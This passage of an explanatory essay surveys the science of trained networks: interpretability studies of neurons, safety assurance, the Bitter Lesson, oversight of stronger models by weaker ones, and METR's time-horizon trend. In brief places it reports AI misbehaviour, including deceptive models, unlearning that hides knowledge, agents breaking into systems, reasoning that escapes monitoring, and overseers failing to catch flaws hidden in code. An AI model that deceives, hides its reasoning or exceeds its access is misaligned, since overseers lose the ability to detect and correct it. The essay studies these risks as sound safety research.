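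Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, while a better but more delicate one has a loss of 0.05 and a λ of 50. With 1,000 examples, the crude solution scores about 135 and the better one about 395, so the learner settles on the crude one, which has the lower score. The learner switches to the better solution after about 8,100 examples, where the two scores are equal. A test at 5,000 examples would have shown no sign of the better solution.

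Jesse Hoogland and colleagues applied the theory to a small language model with about 3 million weights. They estimated λ throughout training and used its changes to divide the run into stages. The stages matched changes in what the model had learned. For example, it learned common pairs of words before longer patterns. But the researchers found the stages after training had finished, and real training only roughly resembles Bayesian learning. Also, λ measures how delicate a solution is, not what it does, so an honest model and a deceptive one could have the same λ.

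In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Jamie Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are starting to form a single science, which they call "learning mechanics". They want it to make quantitative predictions that experiments could prove wrong, and they cite scaling laws and the rules for transferring settings as early successes. Learning mechanics deals mainly with averages and totals, much as the physics of gases deals with pressure rather than individual molecules. This is useful for training a network efficiently, but safety engineers would also need to know how the network behaves in very rare cases.

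### Reading the neurons

Interpretability researchers start with a finished network and try to find out how it produces its answers. For years, studying individual neurons, the simple computing units that make up each layer, looked hopeless because many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things. In an early image model, for example, one neuron reacted to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called *superposition*, was that when a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, unrelated concepts share the same neurons.

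Nick Cammarata, who helped discover that evidence and now works at the company Goodfire, has changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that the early image model was untidy for ordinary reasons, including flaws in its architecture. When he retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

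He also examined Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparent oddities came from a neuron's job gradually expanding. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

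A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but the two figures come from different models and methods. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by examining both what activates neurons and how neurons affect a model's output. One neuron responds to text about two seemingly unrelated topics, password cracking and the Gospels. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John", as in the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their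 outputs to other layers.

Goodfire's follow-up study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested predictions that could have failed. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron tested. From the description alone, another model could tell with 95% accuracy which of two kinds of text, relevant or random, would activate the neuron. It could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is a small but real success at predicting what happens in conditions nobody had observed.

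Understanding single neurons is far from understanding a network. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, reports how many neurons 23 models needed for each token to keep their loss within 2.9% of normal. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If 3% of those 286,000 were unexplained, as in Cammarata's audit of a different model, about 8,600 of the neurons needed for each token would be unexplained. Engineers would also have to understand how the other 277,000 combine.

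Other researchers soon criticised Cammarata's essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture.

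Partial understanding can still be useful, although the critics have a point about scale. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to look for harmful text. This method usually did worse than classifiers trained for the purpose but better than a keyword search, and it needed no labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in models.

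Their most worrying result was that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who judged by the model's answers would think the repair had worked. Interpretability can help by showing whether a repair has dealt with the cause, as accident investigators did after the Comet crashes.

Two leading laboratories have nevertheless moved away from trying to understand networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it was turning towards practical safety problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, made partly because the company needed help investigating misbehaviour by its current models. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier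 Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Although researchers are getting better at reading networks, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### What an engineer would have to show

Regulators can approve a machine without complete knowledge of it, but they need *assurance*, which means enough argument and evidence to justify confidence in its safety. In Downer's example of a critical aircraft system, getting assurance from testing alone would take more than 100,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain how understanding the design provides the assurance that testing can't.

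If a system runs for *n* hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours is only about 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers have also examined the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same test justifies confidence in about 10*n* further hours. Engineers can therefore gain confidence in the first 100,000 hours of service from 10,000 hours of testing, which ten units could complete in about six weeks. Experience from the first year then supports confidence in the second, provided that conditions stay similar.

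Most of this confidence comes from the 95%, and engineers don't have an equivalent for a trained network. For ordinary software, engineers show that the design meets the requirements and that the code matches the design. They also have to show that any code that doesn't come from a requirement is harmless. For example, a programmer who installs a whole mathematical library to use one function would have to show that the rest can do no damage. Since a network's parts don't correspond to requirements, engineers would have to show that nearly all of it was harmless, and 8,600 unexplained neurons would be a serious problem.

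Bloomfield and Rushby think the necessary understanding of machine learning is currently infeasible. They recommend trusting the network as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components that engineers can check. For a dam, a few lines of conventional software could stop a network from opening the gate too far. A driverless car is harder to protect this way because a component that watches for pedestrians has to recognise them, which usually takes another network.

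Better testing would not remove the need for understanding. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, points out that testing gives no formal guarantees and that testers lack good ways to measure coverage. In an ordinary program, they can count the lines of code their tests have run, but a network sends almost every input through the same arithmetic, so running all of it shows very little about how thoroughly the network has been tested.

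AI companies and governments are adapting the *safety case* for AI. This is a document that sets out claims about a system's safety, the evidence for them and the argument connecting the two. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain that the traditional version does not fit AI because developers discover many of a model's abilities after training, whereas an aircraft's designers know what it is supposed to do before they build it. The owner of an AI product may also rely on another company's model, which can change without notice and leave the evidence out of date.

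Lee and colleagues suggest updating the safety case as new test results arrive and, where no correct answer exists, comparing the AI with the people or system it would replace. This advice is sensible for their case study, a government office that uses AI to evaluate bids for contracts, but it helps much less with a danger that no existing system poses. A safety case makes gaps in the evidence easier to see, but researchers still have to develop the science needed to fill them.

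Some faults would remain even if engineers had a complete theory of the network. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that safety depends on the whole system, including the organisation that runs it. They describe a model that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers trained it to predict the cost of treatment as a stand-in for illness. Because less is spent on Black patients with the same conditions, the model underestimated how ill they were. An engineer who understood every weight could still have concluded that the model was working as intended, since it was built to predict cost.

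### Inspection comes before design

With a science of trained networks, engineers could start with a requirement, such as that a coding agent must never alter its tests, and work out which data, rewards and architecture would produce a network that met it. They could also predict how often the network would fail in unfamiliar conditions. Nobody can do this for a frontier model today. Scaling laws and the rules for transferring settings are real design tools, much like Durand and Lesley's charts, but they predict the efficiency of training. The causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues can show that a reward favours cheating, but not what else a network will learn from that reward.

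Interpretability is more like inspecting a finished part than designing one. It could still make today's AI safer, as inspection does for aircraft, and developers could use what they find to change the next training run. Progress since 2023 has been faster than many researchers expected, so networks may not stay unreadable. But the possibility of a future theory of how they work does not justify approving a powerful system now.

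Researchers could test how close they are to a science of trained networks by predicting what the networks will do. Tigges and colleagues used a description of a neuron to write text that activated it more strongly than any they had seen. A harder test would be to examine a model's internals, predict a situation in which it will cheat or deceive someone although it has never done so in a test, and then put it in that situation. Researchers would also have to count the failures they did not predict. If they could do this reliably for a model just out of training, and later for one they had not yet trained, engineers would have the beginnings of a science they could design from, something like aerodynamics.

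## Can AI built on explicit structure match learned AI, and arrive in time?

A safer kind of AI will do little good if few people use it, or if it arrives after dangerous systems have been deployed. Learned systems have usually been more capable than those built on explicit structure. Explicitly structured systems may not have to match them, though, if simpler systems that people can read and check can guard the stronger ones.

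### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own knowledge into their systems. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and methods that make better use of computing power overtake these systems.

He blames the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount of it. But if the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years, and the knowledge that people write in by hand doesn't grow that fast.

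Sutton gives four examples. The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of positions, while most researchers had been trying to build human understanding of the game into their programs. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

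Weather forecasting has since followed much the same pattern, at least for average accuracy. The lesson is a serious problem for claim A if people have to write the AI's causal models themselves.

### What stayed built in

Sutton doesn't compare how the winning systems fail or whether people can stop them. A chess program that makes one absurd blunder in a thousand games can still be the champion, but nobody would accept that failure rate from a system that controls a dam.

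Some of Sutton's winning systems also had a good deal of built-in structure. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, judged chess positions by thousands of features that its engineers had designed, partly with advice from grandmasters. It also had the exact rules of chess, so it could compute the result of every move. Sutton counts search as a general method, but deep search is useful only if the program can predict the results of each step.

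A program can learn those predictions too. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict what it needed for planning and matched an earlier program that had been given the rules. But it trained on millions of games in which the rules never changed and losing did no harm.

Vision networks kept a feature called convolution, which makes a network look for the same pattern everywhere in an image. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested a network with almost none of this structure. It did slightly worse than comparable networks with convolution after training on about 1.3 million images, but better after training on 300 million. This supports Sutton and suggests that built-in structure is most useful when data are scarce.

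Data on the worst disasters are always scarce, and more computing can't supply records of dam failures that never happened. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems Sutton's lesson applies to. It may well not apply to preventing rare disasters.

### Learning from experience

Sutton's later work proposes getting round the shortage of data by letting AI systems collect their own. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that training on human data is approaching its limits and that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from experience. One of its examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind mathematics system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated about 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

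Such agents could also settle causal questions by experiment. But they are trained by being rewarded for the effects of their actions, which Bengio rules out for Scientist AI.

Silver and Sutton accept that agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in. They hope developers can correct a bad reward gradually as people show concern about its effects. That could work for harm that people notice and can undo. In 2026, though, OpenAI took months to discover or disclose some of its agents' misbehaviour.

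### The price of lower ability

Suppose ten companies run powerful agents, and each has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%.

If one company switches to a perfectly safe but less able system, the chance falls only to 17%. The other nine have little reason to follow if their customers prefer the stronger product.

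A guard that all ten companies could add to their existing agents would achieve much more. If it prevented 90% of disasters, each one's risk would fall to 0.2% and the combined risk to about 2%. So LawZero's plan to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail matters more than whether Scientist AI can replace Claude or ChatGPT.

Governments could also require the safer system, as they require airlines to fly certified aircraft. ARIA once hoped for something similar but has become less optimistic.

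A less capable model can also do harm directly. If a hospital chose a much less accurate model because people could read it, patients would die whom the better model would have saved. Readable models aren't always less accurate, as the later pneumonia study showed, but nobody has built one that can do the work of a frontier AI agent.

### Can a weaker overseer judge a stronger agent?

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication. The checker doesn't need to be as clever as whoever found the numbers, and will catch a wrong answer however clever its source.

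Most real decisions have no check like this. An overseer that reads a plan for a new drug has to predict much of what the drug will do. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues had language models play games in which one model oversees another. They rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91% in a game that favors neither side. They estimated that an overseer rated 400 points below the model it oversees would succeed 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 10% of the time when it had to find a flaw that the stronger model had hidden in code. Success fell further as the gap widened.

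An overseer does have some advantages in practice. It can block an action when unsure, and it can demand reasons or inspect the agent's records. But when danger is rare, even an accurate overseer can block far more harmless actions than dangerous ones. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and the overseer catches 99% of dangerous actions while wrongly blocking 1% of harmless ones. It would stop nearly all of the ten, along with about 10,000 harmless actions. A company might soon be tempted to make the overseer less strict.

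### Learned search with exact checking

The best compromise I can see is to have a learned system search for an answer and a small, exact program check it, as AlphaProof did. More computing power makes the search stronger, as Sutton would expect, while the checker can stay simple enough for people to understand.

By late 2026 this combination was solving famous problems. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by the third day of its run. OpenAI's AI solved the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics behind particle physics. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased.

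How much of a task an exact checker can settle varies greatly.

| Task | What an exact check can settle | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Whether every step follows | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Write a program | Whether it meets its specification | Whether the specification leaves out a harm |
| Plan a railway timetable | Whether two trains need the same track at once | How often trains will run late |
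| Design a drug | Whether the molecule breaks a listed rule | What it will do to patients |
| Choose a research direction | Almost nothing | Whether the work will be worthwhile |

AI is also easier to train on tasks whose answers can be checked exactly, because developers can score millions of attempts automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic scoring is possible. So AI is improving fastest at some of the tasks where people can best check its answers.

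Some dangerous tasks are easy to check. A computer can tell whether an attempt to break into a network worked, so an AI can practise until it succeeds. But computers can't check with the same certainty that an action will harm nobody.

### LeCun's planner and the jet engine

Yann LeCun proposed another mixture in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His system would learn a world model, use it to predict the results of several possible sequences of actions, and choose the sequence with the lowest penalty. Engineers would build in some of the system's aims and limits by writing some of the penalties themselves, including safety constraints.

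Suppose a dam controller is designed to generate as much electricity as possible, with a built-in rule against any plan that raises the water above 100 metres. Plan A would generate 50 units and raise the water to 104 metres, while plan B would generate 40 and raise it to 98. If its world model predicts both levels correctly, the controller has to choose B, and an engineer can read the rule that excludes A.

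But the rule applies only to what the learned model predicts. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous plans that would generate more electricity than any safe one, and the model mistakes one dangerous plan in a thousand for a safe one. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous plan looks safe is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

The controller would then choose a dangerous plan. A more powerful planner would be more likely to find such an error because it would consider more plans.

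LeCun often compares AI safety with jet engines. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that a two-engine airliner can fly halfway round the world in complete safety, although engineers never had a general theory of how to make jet engines safe. They refined the design for decades, and the engines became safer as they improved. The comparison fits Downer's account of aviation well, but it assumes that people will still be able to fix the next version after early failures.

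Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun calls the recent incidents with AI agents "totally preventable" and blames sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". Better sandboxes would probably have stopped some of those incidents, but they would not have changed what the agents had learned to do.

Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Tech Times adds that papers from his circle in May 2026 gave mathematical support for the way the company's models learn, but found that current models were still brittle. In October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported that a small model had formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger (Cadot, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, 2026). This result is encouraging for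 the learned world model, but it doesn't test whether built-in constraints hold when a capable agent plans a long task. Outsiders may have to wait for such a test, since AMI Labs and its rivals disclose little about their progress, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

### How much time is there?

The most widely used measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents and fits a curve for how success falls as tasks get longer. In simplified form, the chance of success is

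1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *b* is how steeply success falls. The *time horizon*, *h*, is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reached a horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

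The table extends that trend to some planned dates. The last, March 2028, is OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher, as given in its *Research acceleration* (2026).

| Date | Plan | Time horizon if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | LawZero has demonstrated its first products, and ARIA's programme has finished | About 350 hours |
| March 2028 | OpenAI has an automated AI researcher | About 600 hours |

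If this trend continues, the structured programmes would produce their first real results when AI can do software tasks that take a person about two months. They would then need more time to test those results and persuade companies to use them.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the older data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while one plausible kind of error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also calculates that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

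A model that succeeds half the time is also far from dependable. If *b* were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

Real work seems to be harder still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that an extrapolation from benchmarks gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success in September 2026, while OpenAI's data on its own research tasks gave about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. Some of those tasks may have been impossible for anyone, as Naam discusses, but METR also found weaknesses outside verifiable tasks. When it asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

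This offers only limited reassurance to researchers in the structured programmes. Agents with these weaknesses still broke into real systems in 2026. Better AI also speeds up work on structured designs, but it helps more with proofs than with world models.

Progress may also speed up as AI does more of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic had recently advanced about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). However, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. If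 he is right, there is more time than the trend implies, but METR's figures so far show no sign of a slowdown.

### What a slowdown would buy

Governments could also create more time by slowing AI development. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Those tools would make a slowdown possible, but the letter alone would not cause one.

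Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026): companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

At METR's rate, horizons grow by about 80% in 90 days, so one 90-day wait would cover less than one doubling. Four waits would add about a year if they came on top of the normal schedule. LawZero could use that year to find out whether its first products can guard other companies' agents, but jet engines needed decades of service to become as reliable as they are now.
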